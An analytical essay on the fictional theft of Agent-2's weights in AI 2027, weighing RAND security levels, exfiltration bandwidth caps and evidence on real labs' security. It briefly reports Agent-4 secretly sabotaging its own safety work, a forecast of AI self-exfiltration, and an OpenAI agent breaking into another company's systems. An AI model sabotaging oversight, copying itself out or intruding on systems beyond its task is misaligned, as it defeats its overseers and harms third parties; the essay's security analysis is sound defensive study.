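# The theft of Agent-2's weights in AI 2027 and the security forecast behind it

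## The scenario, the theft and the forecast behind it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence as a story. It was published in April 2025 and runs from the middle of that year to October 2027, when it splits into two endings. The main actors are OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the best AI systems in the world, DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, and the governments of the two countries. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's strongest model. The theft reduces the American lead, and eight months later the narrow lead influences a decision about whether to stop using an AI system that may be working against its makers. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how well the leading American and Chinese companies would protect their models over these years and how capable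 the attackers would be.

The scenario has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first all-time in the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more readable. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he, Kokotajlo and Larsen worked on all parts of the story, and that Dean worked part-time, forecasting computing power and security and helping with the passages that depend on those forecasts. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

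The year in the title is the one the authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. A most likely year can come well before the median if much of the remaining probability lies in a long tail of later years, as it did here. When the group began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median was still 2027.

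Lifland said on AXRP that the authors wrote what they thought most likely on the large points, such as misalignment and the role of government, and then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. A Chinese theft of American weights at some point in the race is arguably a large point, while the February 2027 date and the choice of Agent-2 are details.

Since AI 2027 was published, estimates of the pace of AI progress have moved in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in July 2026 they provisionally raised this to about 75%. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.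 In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance somewhat under 50%. If models worth stealing arrive early and better defences arrive on schedule, the models will be exposed to theft for longer than Dean supposed.

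### Weights, algorithmic secrets and research speed

Training a modern AI model produces an enormous list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, copy it and train it further, without repeating the work and expense of creating it. The original owner can't monitor those copies or switch them off. In the scenario, Agent-2's weights take up several terabytes and are stored on highly secure servers.

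Algorithmic secrets are the methods a company uses to build its models, such as a better training procedure or the knowledge that a promising approach fails. Dean compares a leak of one kilobyte of important secrets in a month with the two terabytes that a thief of weights would have to move. He adds that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. (He puts the difference in bandwidth at around a million times, but his two figures give about two billion.) Secrets are therefore much easier to steal than weights. But weights are a finished model, whereas a thief who has only the secrets must still train one, and DeepCent is short of the computing power for that.

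Agent-2's value as the target of a major intelligence operation depends on how much it speeds up AI research, which AI 2027 measures with the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company gets through as much algorithmic research in one week with its AI systems as it would in a week and a half without them. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person raises it by far less than a factor of 100. It is also relative to the speed of ordinary research. If ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, though only for some weeks or months, because the research would run into diminishing returns that much sooner.

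The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to growth in computing power, which continues at its normal rate, so a multiplier of *m* makes overall progress about (1 + *m*)/2 times as fast as usual. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, which would speed up overall progress by a quarter, and Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, which would double the overall pace.

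A company that steals a rival's ordinary chatbot gets only the current version while the rival carries on with the next, and it could probably have paid for access to something similar anyway. Agent-2 is not for sale, since OpenBrain keeps it for internal research. More importantly, a model that does research speeds up everything the thief develops afterwards, including the stolen model's successor. If one company has a research multiplier of 3 and another has 1.5, then in four months the first does a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic research and the second does six months' worth, so the gap between them grows by six months of work. If the second company obtains the first one's model and can use it equally well, the gap stops growing.

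That last condition does not hold in the scenario. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, and its chips are on average worse and harder to connect to one another. Dean gives the following multipliers for the two companies:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |

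Two months after the theft, DeepCent's research speed almost matches OpenBrain's. By August, OpenBrain has pulled ahead again with newer models, so the stolen model is going out of date. Dean's table has no row for DeepCent without the theft, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 1.5 to 4 comes from Agent-2 and how much DeepCent would have achieved with its own systems.

In Dean's account, leading companies had little reason to lock up their weights in 2025, because freely available models were close behind and it was useful to let many employees work with the weights. From 2026 a lead in research speed can compound, which gives companies a reason to protect it and a rival state a reason to attack at the same time. Unlike the companies, the rival does not have to rebuild its working practices before it acts.

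### From Agent-1 to the dispute over Agent-4

OpenBrain builds Agent-1 mainly to help with AI research, and is using it for that by early 2026. The company's security is then at SL2 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, which is enough to protect against capable hackers who are not trying especially hard. By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3, the level meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insider threats, but it is still far from being able to protect against states.

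China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. For comparison, Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 was competitive with a model OpenAI had released the month before. They think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI presumably had something comparable in-house earlier. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership commits to the AI race. It begins to merge the country's AI research into a collective under DeepCent and sends most new chips to a single protected site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

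Chinese intelligence also steps up its plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. Its hackers believe they can succeed with help from spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Chinese intelligence must therefore choose between stealing Agent-1 now, which would raise Chinese research speed by nearly 50%, and waiting for a later model, which would be more useful but might by then be too well protected to steal.

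In AI 2027, Chinese spies wait until OpenBrain has Agent-2, in January 2027. Only 200 employees, 50 government officials and the spies among them know everything the model can do. The next month, OpenBrain presents it to the American government. The President decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract, but too late to prevent the theft. Chinese spies and hackers copy the weights, and a monitoring system built on Agent-1 detects the unusual traffic. The White House soon learns that a state was behind the theft and responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because the Chinese site has cut its outside connections.

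OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, raises the company's multiplier to 4 in March and 10 by June. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, having deployed the stolen Agent-2 and trained it further. A last spy at OpenBrain also helps DeepCent keep up, by passing on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 until American investigators catch him that month.

The American lead is two calendar months that summer, down from six in mid-2026, but by a rough measure of the research it represents, it has grown since the theft. In mid-2026, at a multiplier of around 1.5, the six-month lead equaled about nine months of ordinary algorithmic research. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 over that summer, so a two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months. The people in the story who speak of being "just two months" ahead are using the unit that makes the lead look smallest. Calendar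 time does matter for how long OpenBrain could stop work before DeepCent caught up, at least while DeepCent keeps its own pace.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, a new model that surpasses any human at AI research, is quietly sabotaging work on its own safety. In October, a memo about this reaches the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model, with DeepCent two months behind. The story has two endings, depending on the decision. In the one that seemed most plausible to the authors, OpenBrain races on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and a small number of humans stay in control. *AI 2040*, the follow-up scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

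### What the Security Forecast adds

In the story, China steals the weights. Dean's supplement gives the reasoning behind that forecast. Its three parts cover the security of each side's weights and secrets, the use of AI for hacking and sabotage, and the chance that an AI system takes over the computers it runs on or copies itself elsewhere. Dean gives figures for most quantities at six dates from December 2024 to December 2027. These quantities include the size of the weights file, the number of employees with access to important secrets, and how many of those employees are leaking them. He bases some of the estimates on anonymous polls at two security workshops, one with 27 respondents in November 2024 and one with about ten in January 2025. He calls many of his predictions highly uncertain.

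The supplement is not an independent check on the scenario, because Dean worked on both and his figures for 2027 follow the branch in which OpenBrain keeps racing. The figures also assume that the theft happens. OpenBrain's security improves after February 2027 partly because China has stolen the weights, and DeepCent's secrecy tightens because it now has those weights to protect. Without the theft, much of the later forecast would have to change.

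Three narrower questions can be tested against evidence from outside the scenario. The first is whether the leading American laboratories really would be as exposed in early 2027 as OpenBrain is, with defences fit to stop criminals but a state attacking them. The second is whether that exposure would lead to a theft, since nobody may attempt one, an attempt may fail, or a rival may get most of what it wants by easier means. The third is how a successful theft would affect later decisions, especially the decision to slow down when a model shows signs of misalignment. This last concern has lasted longer than the details of the scenario. In a November 2026 interview quoted at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), the alignment researcher Christiano said that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed its deployment for safety reasons,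 there was a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen.

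## How security levels are defined and measured

Whether the leading American laboratories would be exposed in early 2027 depends on who attacks them, because defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service. A forecast therefore needs one scale for attackers and another for defences. Dean took both from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which grades attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and defences by "security level", from SL1 to SL5. The numbers correspond, so a laboratory at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker but may well lose its weights to an OC4 attacker.

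### Attackers and defences in RAND's framework

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from leading AI companies, and combined their views with published evidence. They listed 38 methods a thief could use to steal weights, in nine categories. Five categories mainly concern software: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, bypassing that system (for example, by finding a less well protected copy), and attacks specific to AI. The other four cover eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers' products, and recruiting or coercing people. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods.

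The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each grade of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then used the scores to assign protective measures to security levels. For instance, if a method first became feasible for an OC4 attacker, protection against it was added to the SL4 list. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

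Dean summarises the five grades of attacker roughly as follows:

| Grade | Typical attacker | Budget | People | Duration | Prior infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 | Not given | Days | None |
| OC2 | Professional hackers on low-priority jobs | Up to $10,000 | Not given | Weeks | Own computer infrastructure, no inside access |
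| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | About 10 | Months | Major infrastructure or inside access |
| OC4 | Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, standard operations | Up to $10 million | About 100 | A year | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 | Several years | State infrastructure built over decades |

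The budget rises a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. Both grades describe states, and they differ largely in how much the state wants the target. Dean estimates that there are over 100 OC4 operations a year worldwide, while RAND reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The budgets probably understate what a state can do, because it can reuse tools and access paid for in earlier operations.

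OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders, although a disgruntled employee may have no budget or team. RAND groups them because robust defence against each takes a similar investment, and SL3 includes the measures needed against both.

RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for each security level, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. At SL1, staff use multifactor authentication for sensitive accounts and the company installs most software updates within two weeks. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops, and an outside organisation tests the defences. Protection against theft by the company's own employees begins at SL3, where even authorised researchers cannot read the weights directly. They have to work either through software that makes copying difficult or on an isolated network that RAND would limit to 50 people.

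At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that all connections together carry no more than about 5% of the size of the weights in a year. The company also has a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of state-level hacking. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, or inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. No more than 50 GB of data may leave the isolated network each month, and nobody may work on the system alone.

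RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. The extra layers guard against "zero-days", software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. A capable state is likely to know of many, so a company has to assume that some of its layers will fail.

RAND claims less for SL5 than for the levels below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the corresponding attacker, or most operations of that grade, whereas at SL5 someone could "plausibly" claim that the system would stop most operations of the corresponding grade. RAND also considered SL5 impossible to achieve when it published the report.

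### Dean's levels for weights and for secrets

Dean replaces words such as "likely" and "most" with a number, because they leave unclear how often a defence has to work. He also sets separate levels for weights (WSL) and algorithmic secrets (SSL), since the two differ greatly in how hard they are to protect.

A company is at WSL4 if it has a 95% chance of stopping an OC4 attacker who tries to steal the weights of its best model in under two months. The other weight levels are defined the same way. Dean does not explain the choice of two months, but a short limit suits a scenario in which Agent-2 is becoming outdated six months after its theft.

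The two-month limit fits less well with the attacker grades, because an OC4 operation lasts about a year and an OC5 operation lasts several. If the two months cover the whole operation, the attacker loses most of the time that makes the grade dangerous, and WSL5 becomes much easier to reach than SL5. But Dean uses the limit to work out how fast the attacker has to move the data out, so it probably applies only to the copying, and the attacker may have spent years getting into position beforehand.

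For secrets, Dean imagines ranking everything the company learned in the past month by how useful it is, and taking the top 10 KB of plain text. A company is at SSL4 if it has a 95% chance of keeping an OC4 attacker from getting more than 1 KB of that text. In ordinary English, 10 KB is around 1,700 words and 1 KB is around 170.

This definition is precise, but it would be hard to apply. No company keeps such a ranking, and the value of a research result may become clear only later. Word count is also a poor measure of what a thief has gained. One sentence can reveal that a promising approach has failed, so a company could meet the definition of SSL5 and still lose its most useful finding of the month. The definition also leaves out secrets more than a month old, though DeepCent would presumably have found many of them useful, since its models are six months behind OpenBrain's for most of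 the period before the theft.

The abbreviation "WSL" can mean different things. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also separates weights from secrets, but it uses "WSL" for RAND's original 2024 levels. A laboratory at WSL4 in that sense has not necessarily met Dean's 95% test.

### File size and copying speed

Because Dean's weight levels include a time limit, they depend on the size of the file. A thief with two months to copy 10 TB must move 5 TB a month, and one who wants a file half as large can go half as fast. Dean assumes that each weight takes up one byte, so a 10 TB model has about ten trillion weights. His estimates are in the first two rows below, and the third row divides the file size by two months:

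| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights (TB) | 1 or 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Required rate, as given (TB a month) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Size divided by two months (TB a month) | 0.5 or 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |

The second and third rows should be the same, but they differ for December 2025 and December 2026. Copying the weights would take four months at Dean's rate for December 2025 and a little over three at his rate for December 2026, and he doesn't explain why. He also lists the size for December 2024 as 1 TB in one version of the table and 2 TB in another, and only the smaller figure fits his rate. These look like mistakes, and they probably matter little to the forecast, because Dean does not derive the security levels from the rates. But December 2026 is the date closest to the theft, and by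 his definition the thief would then need 4 TB a month instead of 2.5.

The highest rate in the table, 5 TB in a month, is about 1.9 MB a second, or 15 megabits a second, which is within the range of a home internet connection. A large datacenter can send data out far faster, so the size of the file is an obstacle only if the company caps outgoing traffic or notices the extra traffic in time to stop it.

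For a 10 TB model, RAND's suggested cap of 5% a year comes to about 42 GB a month. The thief needs about 120 times as much, and copying the whole file within the cap would take 20 years.

But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only four bits, which would halve Dean's file sizes. Many large models also consist of partly separate components, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is. If it were ten times smaller, the thief of a 10 TB model would need to copy only 1 TB, which would take two years instead of 20. A reduced copy might be less useful to DeepCent, which wants to train the model further, than to someone who only wants to run it.

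RAND's experts disagreed about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely hamper legitimate use. Dean sides with the first group, at least on the caps' importance, and calls restricting fast connections out of datacenters the main challenge of reaching WSL3. RAND asks for a hardware cap on every connection only at SL4; at SL3, a cap is one of several options. So the same level number does not always mean the same measures in the two reports.

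The dependence on file size also means that a company's defences can become less adequate without changing. Suppose a company caps its outgoing traffic at 3 TB a month, so that a thief can take at most 6 TB in two months. That is enough to protect the 10 TB model of April 2027, but not the 5 TB model of December, which is smaller because OpenBrain has found more efficient algorithms. RAND warned in 2024 that capping output might stop being workable if much smaller models became dangerous.

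Bandwidth caps do not protect algorithmic secrets, because the secrets are so small. A connection so slow that stealing the weights would take 20 years could still transmit 1 KB of secrets in a fraction of a second.

### What a single level leaves out

A company's defences are rarely equally good everywhere, and its true security level is that of the weakest route to the weights. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in the defences against another. For example, a company might cap and monitor every connection to its main datacenter while a research team keeps another copy of the weights on an ordinary server. Most of the company's defences would be at SL4, but a thief would go for the copy on the server. Readers can't tell from the level alone which route is weakest.

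A level also doesn't give the chance of stopping a stronger attacker. Under Dean's definition, a company at WSL3 stops at least 95% of OC3 attempts and fewer than 95% of OC4 attempts. It could stop 90% of OC4 attempts or only 10% and still be at WSL3. This is a serious gap in a forecast of theft by a state, because knowing that OpenBrain is at WSL3 is not enough to work out how likely China is to succeed.

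Dean uses fractional levels but does not define the fractions. For example, he puts OpenBrain at WSL 3.3 in December 2026, which could mean that the company has adopted three tenths of the additional measures for WSL4, or that it has some particular chance of stopping an OC4 attacker. The two could be very different, because a company that has adopted nine tenths of the measures may still lack the most important one. Dean rounds these figures down in his whole-number table, so 3.8 becomes WSL3.

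There is also no practical way to measure a 95% chance of stopping a state. If a company hired teams to imitate an OC5 attack in independent tests, it would need 59 tests in a row without a successful theft to be 95% confident that its defences work at least 95% of the time. At up to $1 billion a test, this could cost $59 billion. Real attacks provide little evidence either. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

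In practice, people judge a company's security level by the measures it has adopted, and RAND requires expert teams to test those measures from SL3 upwards. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about what would be effective at SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

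The more pessimistic view is common among people who work in security. Some of them object that it makes no sense to call a system "state-proof", because a state that puts enough people and money into stealing a file will eventually get it, especially if the file is in constant use. This is a good objection to the phrase but a weaker one to the definitions, since RAND describes SL5 as a level at which a top-priority operation would probably fail, and Dean's version allows one attempt in 20 to succeed. If an OC5 attacker made a fresh attempt every two months, each with a 5% chance of success, a company could meet Dean's strictest definition and still have a 46% chance of losing its weights within two years. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but in reality each side would learn from the earlier ones.

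A more practical form of the objection is that companies will not accept what SL5 requires. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for an SL5 facility that would run trained models, with equipment that lets data pass in only one direction. The design limits connectivity and requires fixed software. A company that sells access to a finished model might accept these limits, but OpenBrain uses Agent-2 for research, and researchers constantly change their software. RAND acknowledges that even at SL3, many existing ways of working break the rules, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights. A company under pressure to keep its research moving may well adopt weaker substitutes for these measures and still claim the higher level.

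## How secure American laboratories were expected to be by early 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain protects its weights better each year and is still unprepared for a state when the attack comes. Dean gives the forecast in two versions, one with decimals and one in whole levels:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With decimals | WSL 2.2 | WSL 2.7 | WSL 3.3 | WSL 3.8 |
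| Whole levels | WSL2 | WSL2 | WSL3 | WSL3 |

The theft falls between the last two columns. Some of the rise from 3.3 to 3.8 is OpenBrain's reaction to the theft, so the defences that Chinese hackers meet in February 2027 are probably nearer the lower figure. At its 2026 pace of 0.6 of a level a year, OpenBrain would be at about 3.4 that month. WSL4 is the lowest level meant to stop an intelligence agency, and it covers only a standard operation.

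### Why OpenBrain stays at WSL3

Dean described OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2024 as startups with noteworthy but early-stage security efforts. He assumed that around 1,000 employees at such a company handled the weights in their daily research, whereas one of RAND's options for SL3 is an isolated network for no more than 50 people. He also thought that the companies probably relied for key protections on techniques such as Nvidia's confidential computing, which encrypts data so that whoever runs the machine cannot read it. That presumably helps against a dishonest datacenter technician, but not much against a researcher who has permission to open the model. Dean therefore put these companies at WSL2, but thought that an older company such as Google might already be at WSL3.

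The security forecast gives two explanations for why WSL3 is hard to reach: insiders, and the fast internet connections that leave the datacenters. The two are related, because an employee who can access the weights is a much smaller threat if he cannot send terabytes out of the building. The employee could still carry the weights out, since a single large hard drive would hold all 8 TB of the December 2026 model, so a cap on traffic works only if few people can physically reach the machines.

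OpenBrain also has to protect the cables between its computing campuses. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe these campuses as spread across the country and joined by fibre so fast that they work almost as if they were next door to each other. They are unsure whether the cables, and especially the junctions, would be safe from eavesdroppers. A cap on traffic leaving the company would not prevent eavesdropping, because the campuses have to exchange data quickly to train a model together.

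About 5% of OpenBrain's roughly 3,000 employees, or about 150 people, work on security in early 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland call them highly capable, but the company mostly blocks them from adopting policies that could slow down research. On this account, hiring more security staff would achieve little, and security would improve quickly only where the improvement does not slow research.

Dean thought companies had little reason to accept such drawbacks in 2025 but would restrict outgoing connections in 2026, once a lead in research could compound. He did not think this incentive would take them to WSL4 by early 2027. In his forecast, they reach that level because of the theft and help from the government.

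The security specialists he polled also thought the companies were a long way from being able to stop a state. At the November 2024 workshop, 21 of the 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. The result is better evidence about how secure the companies were than about the date of the theft, because the question covers any American company, any state and a period of five years, so a theft in 2029 would count as much as one in February 2027. People who attend a workshop on AI security may also worry about theft more than their colleagues do.

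### What Anthropic claims to protect against

Anthropic took the step that Dean considered the main challenge of WSL3 sooner than he expected. In May 2025, a month after he published his forecast, the company restricted outbound network traffic to help detect and prevent theft of its weights, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The protection this gives depends on how tight the restriction is. For the 4 TB model that Dean assumed for the end of 2025, a cap would have to be below 2 TB a month to keep a thief from copying the whole file in two months.

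The restriction was part of a set of measures that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the level comes from Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model had not needed these measures, but the company adopted them with Claude Opus 4 because it thought that models it would soon release were increasingly likely to need them.

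Dean had expected companies to strengthen security when their models became valuable for AI research. Anthropic did so because a thief might misuse a model, for example to develop chemical or nuclear weapons. In a later risk report, it again listed weight security among its measures against chemical and biological weapons. Dean's account of the incentives in 2025 left out this reason, which can apply well before a company's weights give it a compounding lead.

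The concern with weapons also affects which thieves the standard covers. Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights, according to policy passages quoted in a critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. These attackers include activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing, and insiders who are sophisticated or whom a state has compromised.

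This is roughly a claim to SL3 in RAND's terms. It is looser than Dean's WSL3, since "most" attempts could mean well under 95% of them. The attack in AI 2027 is a state operation against a particular company and uses coerced employees. Both are among the exclusions, so Anthropic could meet its standard and still lose its weights this way.

Anthropic's policy leaves out these attackers on the grounds that the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for weapons, because a country with a first-rate intelligence service also has weapons scientists and would learn less from the model than a terrorist group would. The reasoning does not apply to a model that speeds up AI research. Most criminals don't have enough chips to do much with Agent-2, but it would be enormously useful to China. A standard designed around weapons therefore leaves out China, even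 though it has the most to gain from stealing the model.

Whether Anthropic meets even the narrower standard is disputed. The critical post notes that the policy promises to withstand corporate espionage teams, yet Anthropic's weights run on machines that belong to cloud companies. It argues that a team of spies at Google, Microsoft or Amazon would be a corporate espionage team with unusually good access, and that the policy's exclusion of "insiders" cannot reasonably cover everyone who works for a cloud provider. One reply says that this threat model is *out of scope for our RSP* and that an update of 14 May settled the matter.

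How Anthropic's policy classifies a cloud provider's staff affects whether the company complies with that policy, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of them either way. OpenBrain builds its own datacenters, and Dean gives one security level for the whole company. A laboratory that runs its models on other companies' machines may be most vulnerable to theft of the weights through an organisation it does not control.

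### Estimates, a test and unanswered letters

The outside estimate closest in time to Dean's forecast comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry that wants to make SL5 possible for American laboratories. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving solidly to SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. A straight line between Dean's figures for December 2024 and December 2025 gives 2.4 for May 2025, which agrees well with her estimate.

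This gives Dean some support, but it is one person's impression. Thiergart pointed out that no company states its level publicly. She also knew AI 2027, which she mentioned in the talk. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's list for SL2 rules out laptops, so her account suggests that even SL2 was too high a rating for some companies.

Differences in security between companies may matter more than the average. AI Futures Project imagines OpenBrain's competitors as three to nine months behind it, but has the Chinese hackers target only OpenBrain. Real hackers could choose another company. If China's best model were six months behind the leader's, a model three months behind would still be worth stealing, and the second-best American company might be much easier to steal from. A forecast for the leading company alone therefore understates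 how exposed American models are as a group.

Dean and Thiergart both single out Google as comparatively strong, but Thiergart added that a Chinese engineer had taken over 500 documents on chip design from the company. In early 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing information about the company's AI development, probably in the same case. Documents are much smaller than weights and many more people handle them, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to protect secrets than of how well Google protected its weights. Google may still have been at WSL3 for weights, as Dean guessed.

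Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not xAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 how to secure advanced AI. Meserole's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) lists layered defences, internal reviews, simulated attacks, access controls and continuous monitoring. He told the subcommittee that new AI capabilities do not require new kinds of security practice, and he did not give a security level for any member company.

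His view is reasonable for attackers up to the level of organised crime, but it is hard to reconcile with RAND's requirements for stopping states. SL4 requires hardware caps on every connection, and one route to SL5 requires a tamper-proof device that nobody had built. If the member companies were close to SL4, one might expect their representative to have mentioned it, although companies also have good reasons not to tell attackers how strong their defences are.

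Tested results are even scarcer. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #192* that red-teamers, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, had got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, through flaws in third-party products. He added that OpenAI also does most of its work on Slack. Dean had named Slack as one way to steal algorithmic secrets without an insider's help, and the break-in confirms that the route exists. It does not show that the attackers could have reached the weights, but researchers' messages would help a thief work out who has access to them and how the systems around them work.

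To get better information, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote in April 2026 to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, along with Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the datacenters. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), they asked each company whether it believed it could robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers. They also asked how many people had direct or indirect privileged access to the weights, how that number had changed, and whether the company would notify the government of a theft. They wanted answers by 26 May.

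Answers to the question about access would test Dean's figure of 1,000 directly but imperfectly, because the senators also counted people with access to "weight-adjacent assets". A company's belief about its own defences would be weaker evidence, but an admission that it could not stop China would be hard to dismiss because it would be against the company's interest. None of the nine companies appears to have published its answers.

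In August, Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary about models that companies use internally and have not disclosed, as Agent-2 is. In the letter, which his office published as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he asked how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful of these models. He wrote after an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems during internal work. OpenAI took several days longer than the victim to realise that its own model was responsible. Copying weights involves far more data than such a break-in and should be easier to notice, but the delay is not a good sign for a company that would have to catch a theft in progress.

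Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights illegally, and asked what they were doing to prevent it. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters report by Alper, quotes his warning that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no replies to Khanna seem to have become public since.

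Alper notes that few thefts of weights are known, whereas American companies have often accused Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs. The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that the defences work, because states rarely publicise a successful operation and a victim may not notice one. Answers to Khanna's question would have a similar weakness, since a company that reports no attempts may have attracted none or may be bad at detecting them. A company that reported many attempts would at least show that it can detect some of them.

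Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that Dean's forecast of WSL3 is about right for the best-defended companies and possibly too high for the rest. Anthropic's claim, if true, means it reached that level earlier than he expected. But outsiders cannot place OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI on the scale with confidence, and no public evidence shows that any laboratory could stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

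### Does a delay help the defenders?

Dean's figures are for calendar dates, but the timing of the theft depends on the model's capability, because China has one good chance to steal a model and waits for one that is worth it. If AI progresses more slowly than in the scenario, that model arrives later, and the defenders may be better prepared by then.

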